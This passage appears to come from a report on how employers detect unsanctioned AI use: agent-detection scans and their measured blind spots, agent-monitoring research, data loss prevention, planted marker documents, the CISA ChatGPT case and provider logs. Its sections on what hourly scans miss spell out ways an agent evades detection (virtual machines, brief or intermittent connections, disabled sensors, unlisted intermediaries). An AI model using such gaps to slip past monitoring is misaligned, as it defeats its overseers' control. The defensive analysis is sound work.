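Finding AI software on a computer does not usually show which account someone used. GitHub Copilot is a partial exception, because its personal, Business and Enterprise plans have different web addresses, which the catalogue lists separately. But the scanner could not look up this type of entry on the version of Windows that the researchers tested.

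They evaluated Agent Detector on one workstation, which belonged to the first author, with three groups of programs:

- Twelve synthetic agents, written in three programming languages. They contacted real AI services or stand-ins for them, using an invalid key, so no model ever replied. Most also kept a shell open throughout.
- Three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as a script that contacts a model but cannot run commands.
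- Nine benign workloads. Three were behavioural twins of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one targeted a known weakness of Agent Detector.

Each program ran for about half a minute, and the researchers ran the whole set five times. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. One looked only for the program names of known AI tools. A "script rule" flagged any program that runs scripts, such as Python, if it had an encrypted connection and a shell beneath it. An "any-program rule" applied the same two conditions to every program. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

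| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Script rule | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

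As expected, both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. But their precision depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Without the twins, which the researchers built to defeat such rules, precision would have been about 0.9 for both. The rules also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

The paper is about agents, so it does not count the AI components towards precision or recall. An employer looking for unsanctioned use should care about these components almost as much as about agents. A script that sends test reports to a model and saves the answers is a disclosure risk even if it cannot run commands.

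Agent Detector's perfect scores rest on very few cases. It raised no false alarms among nine benign workloads, but at the same confidence level its false positive rate could still be about one in three. Canale and Soulis also think the scores overstate how well their tool works. Two of the twelve agents count as detected although Agent Detector found them in only three of the five runs. Some of the test cases had exposed errors in earlier versions, and the researchers corrected these errors before running the same cases again. One early version flagged a benign workload, and the next missed all four agents whose providers use shared hosting. Finally, every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence is freshest. When run with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would use it, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents.

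The researchers also checked nine real AI products on the same workstation. Agent Detector gave the expected status for all nine, but the list of expected results came from a script that reads the same kinds of records. The check also showed that "active" means only that some part of a product is running, because two AI applications had installed background services that run whether or not anyone uses them. It also showed that an earlier catalogue had reported leftovers of a tool that was not installed, because another product had started to use the same folder. Where a finding could lead to someone losing a security clearance, an analyst should confirm that the person used the tool before accusing them.

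### What an hourly scan misses

The operating system's table of connections lists the IP address at the other end of each connection but not the name of the service. A few providers, including Anthropic, reserve a range of addresses for their own service, so Agent Detector can identify a connection to that range for as long as it lasts. For a provider on shared hosting, Agent Detector has to check the laptop's temporary store of recent name lookups, whose entries soon expire.

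To measure how soon Agent Detector loses the ability to attribute a connection, Canale and Soulis ran agents that each kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, Groq or the aggregator OpenRouter. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and ran the test three times. All the agents stayed connected, but Agent Detector could not attribute any connection after 295 seconds. OpenAI's lookups expire fastest. Agent Detector could attribute the connection to OpenAI for 55 seconds in one test, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third.

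This is a serious weakness for a tool that runs once an hour. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and nothing else on the laptop looks up the provider's name, an hourly scan has at best about a 1 in 12 chance of running within those 295 seconds. For OpenAI, whose window is 55 seconds, the chance is about 1 in 65. Agents that close and reopen their connections are easier to identify, because each new connection can trigger a new lookup. In a second test with such agents, 25 of the 31 scans that found a connected agent could attribute the connection.

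A scan can miss an agent that connects intermittently, because the connection may be closed when the scan runs. The researchers tested an agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed its connection between calls, scanning it 40 times at random intervals. The agent had a connection open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 54%). The connection and a shell were present together in only four scans.

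An employee who runs such an agent all day would still have trouble avoiding detection. If the scans are independent, eight hourly scans at 38% each would catch the agent at least once about 98% of the time. If the agent works for only one hour, the chance is 38%. For a provider on shared hosting, Agent Detector must find both the connection and the shell to reach the confidence level required for an alert. At a rate of four in 40 per scan, eight scans would succeed at most 57% of the time. Nobody has measured how long real agents keep their connections open, so these figures only illustrate how much detection depends on the pattern of use.

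The scan has other blind spots whichever provider an agent uses. An hourly scan will usually miss a script that finishes within seconds. It also misses agents that reach a model through an unlisted intermediary, and agents inside a virtual machine, whose processes and connections do not appear in the main system's tables. An employee with administrator rights could also disable the sensor, although the missing hourly report would be a warning. High-security employers have good reason to withhold those rights anyway.

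### Continuous logging

A sensor that records events as they happen avoids most of the timing problems. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record every new process, every connection, and every name lookup with the program that made it. An analyst could then search for programs that looked up an AI service and then started a shell. Canale and Soulis expect such a rule to catch short-lived scripts, and it would not depend on the temporary store of lookups. But the employer has to collect and store far more data, and the log does not show what is installed or how it is configured. Canale and Soulis did not test the rule, so its advantage over hourly scans is plausible but unmeasured.

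Some research systems record much more. *AgentSight* (Zheng and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the core of the operating system. The monitor intercepts an agent's encrypted exchanges with the model, extracts what the agent was trying to do, and links this to its actions on the computer. The link can be lost if an agent leaves instructions in a file that an unrelated program later carries out. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange between the agent and the model, then passing the label on to the files, connections and processes that follow from it. The paper reports an average overhead below 8%.

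That overhead may be acceptable on a few sensitive machines, and the records would be valuable after an incident at a weapons laboratory. But both systems capture conversations as readable text, so they are as intrusive as content inspection. They are also meant to help explain what an agent did, not to establish whether the employer had approved its use.

A periodic scan can sometimes recover a nearly continuous record. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that Uber ran for more than ten months, eventually on over 7,200 computers. Each hour, the sensor reads the files in which three coding tools, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, store their sessions, so it recovers all the prompts, reasoning and actions recorded since the last scan. A scan takes 0.182 seconds on average. The method works because these tools keep good records, but a home-made script need not keep any.

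Uber uses the system to find attacks and leaked passwords, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would find unapproved tools. The alerts can create a lot of work. Human analysts judged 49% of those they received to be false, often because a session involved a large and complicated codebase. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers. Uber keeps the data for 13 months and lets only security staff see it.

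### Commercial discovery tools

Security companies now sell similar tools. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security products would find agents on Windows computers, starting with one called OpenClaw. The products could later find more than 20 agents across Windows and macOS. Microsoft's inventory has one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent, so a person who uses Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop counts as a single agent.

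An employer that already uses the required security software does not have to install anything else, which is a large practical advantage over a research tool. The inventory shows when an agent first appeared, when it last changed, and whether it can act without asking the user. But the tool looks for a fixed list of products, so it would miss the home-made script in the table above. It also raises no alerts, so someone has to check the inventory. For defence and government employers, the main obstacle may be that Microsoft does not offer the feature in sovereign and national clouds, the separate versions of its services in which many such bodies keep their data.

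CrowdStrike, another security vendor, says it found over 500 agents at a customer whose own inventory listed 150, and that another customer, which had approved no agent development, had more than 70 active agents. CrowdStrike chose these examples and has a product to sell. The counts also depend on what is treated as one agent. A tool that counted every project folder would report 15 agents where Microsoft reports one. Still, the examples are consistent with the other evidence that employers' own lists are badly incomplete.

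### Models that run on the computer itself

Checking employees' computers matters most for detecting open-weight models that run locally. VentureBeat's *Your developers are already running AI locally* lists the main signs of a local model: very large model files, a program that accepts requests from other software on the same machine, and repeated heavy use of the graphics processor. None of these is conclusive, since video editing and scientific simulation, for example, also use the graphics processor heavily.

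Published detection rules automate part of the search by monitoring events continuously. Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* flags the launch of known programs for running models, such as Ollama and LM Studio, and of some Python libraries for AI work. *LLM Model File Creation* flags new files in the formats that models usually come in. Both rules belong to Splunk's collection *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks*, which also covers lookups of sites that distribute models. In a contractor's finance department, any of these events would be unusual enough to follow up. At an AI developer they happen all day, so the rules would be nearly useless without an accurate list of which people and machines may run which models.

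Agent Detector also looks for local models, and in the evaluation it found all the cases it should have. However, the evaluation ran no real models. It used two small programs, one that behaved like a local model server and one that loaded a file with a telltale name. Canale and Soulis claim only partial coverage of local models, because the tool relies on default settings and known file names.

An employer with a reason to examine a particular computer can learn much more. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three popular tools on clean Windows and Linux systems, put ten prompts through each one, shut the systems down and searched the disks. LM Studio, a desktop application, had saved every prompt and response with the time and the model's name. Ollama had saved all the prompts typed at its command line but not the responses. Murtuza recovered anywhere from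 none to all of the prompts given to llama.cpp, the engine that the other two build on, depending on how it was used.

An employer should give little weight to Murtuza's suggestion that a suspect's choice of tool may indicate technical skill and an awareness of forensic methods, because many engineers prefer command-line tools for everyday reasons. The study assumes that the investigator has full access to the machine and that its user took no advanced steps to hide anything. Such an examination is also highly intrusive, because LM Studio can retain text from documents the employee has since deleted, and the saved chats may include private conversations.

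## Inspecting the content that employees send

Network logs and endpoint scans mainly show which service or program an employee used, and rarely show whether the employee gave it sensitive material. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects the outgoing text and files, so it can also catch someone who puts forbidden material into an approved tool. It works best on material whose form or wording the employer knows in advance, and worst on knowledge that nobody has written down.

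Employers used data loss prevention (DLP) tools on email and file transfers long before chatbots existed. The best-known early case of employees putting confidential content into a chatbot happened at Samsung in 2023. According to press reports at the time, engineers in its semiconductor division pasted source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT within weeks of being allowed to use it. Samsung then banned generative AI tools on its devices.

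### Where the software can read a prompt

DLP needs readable text, so it has to work before TLS encrypts the prompt or at a point where the employer can decrypt it.

A browser extension can read what an employee types, pastes or attaches on a chat page before anything leaves the computer. It can also warn the employee while they can still change the text. It works only in browsers where it is installed, and does not cover scripts or desktop programs.

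Software elsewhere on the device can cover some of those. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a check that runs inside a coding agent and holds back each prompt until a second model has judged it. Simpler checks need little computing power. For example, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which detects personal data and passwords, can run on a laptop or in a browser, according to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026).

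A proxy can inspect prompts from any program whose traffic it can decrypt, including scripts that employees write themselves, but decryption introduces security risks.

An organisation can also send all approved use through its own gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers. For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway checks each prompt before an outside provider receives it, and blocks the prompt if the check cannot finish. A gateway is well suited to finding sensitive material in approved use, because the employer already has the full text and knows who or what sent it. It cannot check what employees send through personal accounts, because those prompts do not pass through it.

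When DLP software finds sensitive content, it can log the event, warn the employee or block the message. PayPal's gateway can also delete the sensitive words, or replace them with realistic substitutes and put the originals back in the model's answer. Substitutes work well for names and account numbers but would work badly for much engineering, because a model given a false temperature will use it in its calculations.

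### Patterns and lists

A pattern describes the format of a piece of text, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. The employer has to know the format in advance. That is easy for payment cards and fairly easy for part numbers or document control numbers, which organisations issue in a fixed form. A long DNA sequence is also recognisable because it uses only four letters, but a simple pattern would match a tomato's sequence as well as a dangerous pathogen's.

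The shape of a string is often not enough to identify it. The same sixteen digits can be a card number in one sentence and an order number in the next, so better detectors also look at context, as the one in Hsu and Berlin's *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) does. Technical writing is difficult because it is full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with a model that recognises names. On text from maths tutoring, Presidio found 75% of the personal details, but only 25% of what it flagged was personal. In a test on 1,124 chatbot queries in *SurrogateShield* (2026), about half of the dates that Presidio flagged as birth dates were something else.

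Patterns also miss incomplete information. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the personal details that appeared in full, but only 2% of partial ones, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, found 84% of the partial ones. In the most sensitive categories, which include health and religion, Presidio found 7% and Claude found 77%.

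Exact matching checks prompts against a list of protected values that the employer supplies, such as project codenames, staff numbers or sample identifiers. The software can store each value as a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that the list does not show the values in plain text. Someone has to keep the list up to date, and a codename that is also an ordinary word will cause false alarms. A prompt that describes a project without naming it will not match.

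The same technique works on whole files, but Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) note in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* that a hash of a complete file finds only an exact copy. A hash of the file's text alone still matches after someone converts the file to another format, but not after they edit a single character.

### Document fingerprints

Fingerprinting can find part of a known document inside a longer message. The software splits each protected document into overlapping sequences of words, hashes each sequence and stores the hashes in a database. It then hashes every outgoing text the same way and raises an alert if enough hashes match.

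Suppose the protected text is a 200-word paragraph and the software uses sequences of five words. The first sequence covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and so on to the end, which gives

200 − 5 + 1 = 196 sequences.

Each word belongs to at most five of the paragraph's 196 hashed five-word runs. If an employee changes one word and pastes the rest, at least 191 hashes still match, and the software will almost certainly raise an alert. If the employee paraphrases the paragraph, almost none match, although the provider has received the same information.

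The number of matches that triggers an alert is a compromise. A 25-word sentence copied exactly produces only 21 matches. A threshold low enough to catch it may also catch email signatures, legal disclaimers and other standard text that appears in both protected and harmless documents. Shapira and colleagues report that companies dealt with this by maintaining lists of permitted text by hand, which takes a lot of work.

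They proposed a more tolerant fingerprint. It allows gaps within a sequence and sorts the words of each sequence alphabetically, so it can still match some text after a writer reorders a sentence or replaces a few words. It also ignores sequences that are common in the organisation's non-confidential documents. In their preliminary evaluation it did better than ordinary fingerprinting. However, the database grows quickly. If the software may skip up to two words within each five-word sequence, their formula gives 2,916 sequences for the 200-word paragraph instead of 196. The method also depends on some of the original wording. An expert's fresh explanation may share only standard technical terms with the protected document, and those terms appear in published papers too.

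Fingerprinting cannot detect knowledge that was never in a document. A weapons physicist can describe a design problem from memory in three sentences of ordinary technical English. A biologist may use a chatbot to plan an experiment before writing any protocol, and an AI researcher may discuss a new training method the day it occurs to them. In these cases there is no file to fingerprint, codename to match or label to read. This gap is modest in most companies, which mainly worry about customer records and existing files, but in an organisation that handles dangerous capabilities it may cover much of what the employer most wants to protect.

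### Labels and markings

A sensitivity label records how sensitive someone has judged a document to be. The label may be a hidden tag in the file, a visible marking on the page, or both. DLP software can then apply a simple rule, such as blocking any upload of a file with a certain tag. The software does not have to judge the content, so this method works equally well on drawings, which text-matching methods handle poorly.

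The method depends on people labelling their work correctly. Organisations that handle classified material have an advantage because their staff already have to mark documents. Rough notes and early drafts are the most likely to lack a label. Labels are also easy to lose. Shapira and colleagues note that a tag can stay with a file even after another program compresses it, but a paragraph copied from the file into a chat box does not carry the tag. A visible marking reaches the provider only if the employee copies that part of the page.

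### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples what sensitive text looks like, so in principle it can flag a document that nobody has registered or marked. It needs many examples of both sensitive and harmless text. A weapons programme would therefore have to collect some of its most sensitive writing in one place, and it may have to protect the resulting classifier as carefully as the documents.

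*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, which trained officials had marked with a classification level when they wrote them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99% accurate on the raw cables. But many cables still had markings in the text, such as an "(S)" for "secret" at the start of a paragraph. On a set of 16,000 cables from which the researchers had removed these markings, accuracy fell to 86%. The samples may have differed in other ways, but the first score was probably near-perfect mainly because the classifier recognised the markings.

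The best model on the cleaned cables, BERT, found 87% of the sensitive ones, and 92% of those it flagged were sensitive. About half the cables in the set were sensitive, so these figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive ones. At that rate, an office where nearly all text is non-sensitive would have many false alarms to review. The researchers also counted documents marked "for official use only" as non-sensitive, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn to let such documents through. The cables were also finished documents, so the results may not hold for prompts, which can be as short as two lines.

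A general language model can classify text without this training, by following written instructions. PolicyGuard gives a model a 106-line policy in plain language, which a security officer can edit. Park and colleagues tested it on 927 synthetic prompts to coding agents. It stopped 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Half the checks took less than 0.7 seconds.

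The results depend heavily on the model. With the same policy, three other models stopped between 64.1% and 89.7% of the prompts. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which hosts the best-scoring model, and OpenAI, which developed it.

The test was also easier than the problem at a weapons contractor. In the full set of 2,000 prompts, more than a quarter of those that PolicyGuard was supposed to stop were attempts to manipulate the classifier, not disclosures. Most of the confidential business material carried restriction markings, and the policy included an instruction to look for them. Four of the 13 prompts that PolicyGuard missed contained business information without markings. Park and colleagues did not test the system against people deliberately trying to defeat it.

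PolicyGuard also judges each prompt separately, so it might correctly pass every message in a long conversation and still miss what the employee reveals across them. This could matter for national security work. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general who now runs an AI company, told ClearanceJobs that combining several sensitive but unclassified sources can produce something that needs to be classified Secret or higher.

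### What tests of detection have found

Most published tests concern personal data. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently ran OpenAI's detector on 32 sets of text. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) looked for sensitive columns in data tables, which is relevant to uploaded spreadsheets. Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, tested prompts from invented business situations, some containing proprietary information. The table lists selected results alongside the tests already described.

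| Test | Detector | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala | Privacy Filter | General synthetic personal data | 86% | 85% |
| Uppala | Privacy Filter | Synthetic medical consultations | 32% | 82% |
| Uppala | Privacy Filter | English financial text | 64% | 49% |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Presidio | Maths tutoring text | 25% | 75% |
| *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* | Two language models | Columns in data tables | 49% and 57% | 94% and 97% |
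| Zainab and colleagues | BERT | Diplomatic cables without markings | 92% | 87% |
| Park and colleagues | PolicyGuard | Synthetic prompts to coding agents | 95% | 96.5% |
| Desai and colleagues | SafeGPT | Synthetic business prompts | 41% | 68% |
| Desai and colleagues | Keyword list | The same prompts | 61% | 100% |

The rows are not directly comparable because, for example, Uppala counted each name or number separately, while Park and colleagues counted whole prompts. But the table shows how much a detector's performance depends on the text it checks. 86% of Privacy Filter's flags were correct in one set and 32% in another, so an employer can't rely on a published figure without testing the detector on its own text.

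The percentages reported for SafeGPT are consistent with a test of only 50 prompts, 22 of them sensitive. On such a test, a rule that flagged every prompt would have 44% precision, slightly better than SafeGPT's 41%, and would catch every sensitive prompt. A plain keyword list had higher precision and recall than SafeGPT, though it still flagged half the harmless prompts. The paper's introduction claims 92% precision and 87% recall, but its results for these prompts do not support those figures.

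Measured recall also depends on what the test labels count as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin, who work for Cisco, set their detector to wrongly flag at most 1 in 1,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier. They measured its recall on synthetic text with two sets of labels. For US social security numbers, recall was 92% with their own labels and 24% with the original ones, although the detector's output was the same. The original labels counted many bare strings of characters as identifiers when nothing in the sentence showed what they were. Two AI judges agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases, so neither set is fully reliable.

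Employers who build their own detector may not need much training data. Uppala found that an older language model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of English personal data, or about 1,000 for medical text. A weapons laboratory could label that many prompts in a few weeks. It is not yet known whether so few examples would be enough to detect design knowledge, which is far more varied than names and account numbers.

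None of these studies tested a commercial DLP product on employees' real prompts, and none covered weapons designs, pathogen protocols or unreleased AI research. Independent tests of this kind seem to be lacking. The published results support using DLP to catch careless disclosure of personal data, passwords and marked documents, but they are very weak evidence that it can recognise dangerous technical knowledge.

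### Planted marker documents

An employer can also plant documents that nobody has a legitimate reason to send anywhere. Each contains a unique phrase, name or number that the DLP software scans for. Because this marker exists nowhere else, a match is almost certainly genuine, which is a large advantage over a classifier.

A pathogen laboratory could put a dummy inventory with an invented sample number in a restricted folder. If that number appears in traffic to a chatbot, the laboratory knows that someone or something copied the file's content. Such markers may be particularly useful against agents, which can read a whole folder and send its contents to a model without the employee choosing each file. A match therefore does not prove intent, because the employee may only have given an agent too much access.

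Markers can also help to trace a leak. If each recipient's copy of a report contains a slightly different harmless phrase, investigators may be able to tell which copy a leaked passage came from. Someone else could have used that copy, though, so a match doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it.

The method covers only people and programs that touch the planted files. It misses an employee who works from memory or summarises a document without the marker. The employer also has to keep a secret record of the markers and make sure that a planted document cannot mislead staff who take it for real. An invented sample number is fairly safe, but a false safety limit in a laboratory protocol could injure someone. Published measurements of how often markers catch unsanctioned AI use seem to be lacking.

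### The CISA case

The fullest public account of content alerts in a security organisation is a Politico report of 27 January 2026 about Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The report relied on four anonymous officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, and is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026).

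Gottumukkala arrived at CISA in May 2025 and soon asked its information office for special permission to use ChatGPT. According to Politico, DHS blocked the service for its other employees, who had an internal chatbot that kept their text on federal networks. Gottumukkala then uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. None were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", meaning they were sensitive and not for public release.

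The officials said CISA's security sensors flagged the uploads in August, with several alerts in the first week alone. Senior DHS officials then led a review of whether the uploads had harmed government security, and the department's acting general counsel and chief information officer took part. Gottumukkala went through the uploaded material with senior DHS officials. He also met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle such documents. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

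CISA gave a different account. Its spokesperson said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", that the use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used it in mid-July under an exception that some other employees also had. Hansen points out in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* that this timeline conflicts with Politico's. Both could be right if the alerts came weeks after the uploads, but the public evidence does not establish whether they did.

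On 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala with questions that any investigator would need to answer. Grassley (2026) asked for the reason for the exception, its intended and actual scope, the uploaded documents and the review's findings, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The move may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

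If Politico's account is right, content inspection detected uploads that other controls could not. The exception had removed the block on ChatGPT, and a log of connections would have shown only permitted use. The sensors still flagged the files' contents but apparently did not block the uploads, since officials described repeated alerts about completed ones. It is unclear what the sensors matched. If they matched the marking, the files were easy to detect, and the same information typed from memory might have raised no alert.

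Ensar Seker, a security executive quoted by ClearanceJobs, stressed that the cause was "an exception granted", not a lack of tools or awareness. An exception should therefore specify the permitted data as well as the tool, and have an end date that the software enforces. Otherwise an analyst who receives an alert cannot easily tell whether the upload broke a rule.

Seniority makes this harder. One of the anonymous officials alleged that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get access. Whether or not that is fair, staff may find it difficult to refuse a request from the head of their agency or to investigate him. CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel both worked under Gottumukkala, so it made sense for the parent department to lead the review. A contractor or laboratory could similarly arrange in advance for alerts about its most senior people to go to a board member or an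 outside security authority.

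## What model providers can see and tell an employer

Network monitoring, endpoint scans and content inspection all depend on equipment or software that the employer controls. The model provider has its own record of an employee's exchanges with the model, even when the employee uses a private phone at home. But the provider does not know the employer's rules, and it usually has no duty to tell the employer what it knows.

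### What a provider records

Suppose a microbiologist at a pathogen laboratory opens a personal ChatGPT account, pays by card and uploads a draft protocol. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may then hold:

- the microbiologist's name, contact details, date of birth, payment details and past transactions
- every prompt and uploaded file, and any data from connected services
- the IP address, date and time of each request, with the time zone and approximate location
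- the device's name, operating system and identifiers

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a longer list, including the model's thinking steps, pages from the Chrome browser and, on phones, the names of installed apps. Providers also keep the output of their own safety systems, such as classifier scores for conversations.

Some of these details can reveal the employer. The microbiologist may have registered with a work email address, connected from the laboratory's network, or used a laptop whose name follows the laboratory's naming scheme. But even a provider that recognises the laboratory cannot tell whether the laboratory approved the use.

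### How long the records last

Investigations often start weeks after the event, so retention periods matter. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for personal Claude accounts. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, covers company accounts, and Google publishes similar guidance for Gemini at work.

| Service | Provider | Usual period for chats | Exceptions |
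|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for banned accounts, security or legal reasons |
| Claude, personal account | Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, 7 years for their safety scores |
| Gemini, personal account | Google | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 72 hours for temporary chats, up to 3 years for chats that a person has reviewed |
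| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Indefinite, or a period of at least 30 days that the employer sets | 6 years for the activity feed |
| Gemini, work account | Google | The employer chooses, for example 3 months, 3 years or indefinite | 72 hours if history is off |

Separate data retention rules apply to software that calls a model directly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

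When an employee deletes a personal chat, the provider's copy is usually gone within a month. An employer that hears about a temporary Gemini chat a week later is too late to recover it. Providers keep flagged chats longer, but their safety systems flag dangerous requests, not other companies' secrets, so a leaked component drawing might never be flagged. Google also disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, so the copy it keeps for three years may not identify anyone.

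### Logs of company accounts

An employer that buys company accounts can get some of these records itself. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* explains the basic method for Claude Enterprise. An owner of the company's workspace requests an export and receives a link, valid for 24 hours, to download the past 180 days of events. Each entry gives the time, user, event and item affected, plus the IP address, device identifier and program where available. Events include sign-ins, new and deleted conversations, and file uploads.

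Suppose a missile contractor has cleared its Claude accounts only for administrative text. The log might show that an engineer uploaded a file late one evening from an unfamiliar address, but not what the file contained. To read the file, the contractor would need the Compliance API, which lets security software retrieve chats and files. It also covers sessions of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

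The contractor has to switch this interface on before it needs the records. Anthropic captures the activity feed and the transcripts of sessions on employees' machines only while the interface is on, and nobody can recover what it missed. The interface also cannot return chats that the employer's own retention setting has deleted. Someone has to read the results too, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", as the lesson puts it. An employer can also have every prompt sent to its own server, which allows or refuses it before Claude answers.

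These logs are the best evidence that someone has put forbidden material into an approved account. They can show the user, the time and the full text, but they don't cover personal accounts.

### Accounts opened with a company email address

Some employees open a personal account with their work address, and a provider can find those accounts by searching for the part of the address after the @ sign. Anthropic's *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain* sets out the steps:

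1. An administrator proves that the company controls the domain by publishing a code in its DNS records.
2. Anthropic shows the administrator every individual Claude account on that domain that is outside the company's workspace. The list gives the email address, the type of plan, the creation date and the date of last activity.
3. If the company wants to, it can then "claim" the accounts. Anthropic notifies all the users at once and gives them 30 days to move their chats into the company's workspace or start fresh.
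4. At the deadline, Anthropic closes any accounts that remain and deletes their data.

The list in step 2 is useful because it includes people who may never have appeared in a network log, but it does not show that they broke a rule. An employee may have opened the account before the company had a policy, or may use it only to plan holidays. The date of last activity does not show what the person did.

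Claiming the accounts can destroy evidence. An employee who has uploaded restricted material receives a notice and can choose to start fresh, after which Anthropic deletes the old chats. If employees move their chats instead, the employer can see them, as Anthropic's *Respond to an Enterprise domain claim on your Claude account* warns employees. Claims are also irreversible. An employer that suspects a serious disclosure should therefore export the list of accounts and take legal advice before claiming any of them.

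The service is available only to Enterprise customers. A weapons laboratory that bans Claude and has no contract with Anthropic can't use the service to find out which staff have accounts, even though a laboratory would most want this information when it has a ban in place.

OpenAI offers less. It lets a company verify its domain but allows claims only in approved cases. OpenAI's *Onboarding employees with existing ChatGPT accounts* suggests that employers ask staff whether they have an account under their work address. Once an employer adds such a person to its Enterprise workspace, it may require them to move their data or export it and close the personal workspace within seven days.

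Neither company's process covers accounts registered to a private email address. OpenAI recommends that employees keep a separate account like this for personal use.

### Admitting only company accounts

An employer can also ask a provider to refuse personal accounts on the company's network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how this works for Claude. The employer's proxy decrypts each request and adds a line listing the identifiers of approved workspaces. Anthropic refuses the request if the account's workspace is not on the list. The check covers the website, the desktop app and programs that use an access key, so it also blocks an employee's own script running on a personal key. Cloudflare, a network company, documents similar controls for Google Workspace and Microsoft accounts.

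This is mainly a way to prevent use, but it can help with detection because the proxy can log each refusal. A single refusal is weak evidence, since an employee may have opened the site without noticing which account was signed in. Repeated attempts from a restricted laboratory would be worth asking the employee about.

ChatGPT's version produces fewer such signals. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the site hides unapproved workspaces from anyone who has an approved one, so the proxy has no refusal to log for these employees. The employer must separately block use without an account. It must also install its own certificates for the desktop and mobile apps, which otherwise reject an intercepting proxy.

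Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers the version of this restriction for US government agencies, says that requests without the added line are not restricted. Traffic from an employee's home computer does not pass through the employer's proxy, so it never gets the line.

The table shows the three services together for an employee of a Claude Enterprise customer. A company laptop that sends its traffic through the company's proxy counts as on the office network, wherever it is.

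| Where | Account | Company logs | Search by email domain | Network restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Company account | Recorded | Not needed | Admitted |
| Office network | Personal, work address | No record | Listed | Refused |
| Office network | Personal, private address | No record | Not listed | Refused |
| Own computer at home | Personal, work address | No record | Listed | No effect |
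| Own computer at home | Personal, private address | No record | Not listed | No effect |

The last row is the most worrying for an organisation with dangerous knowledge, because an expert who works from memory needs no company file or device, and none of the three services reveals that use. A company can at least limit what such an account can reach. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* explains how to stop outside Claude accounts from connecting to services such as Gmail and Slack through a company address.

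### How providers detect misuse

When an employee uses a private account at home, the provider is the only organisation likely to notice a dangerous conversation. Providers run classifiers over much of their traffic to flag dangerous conversations about subjects such as biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

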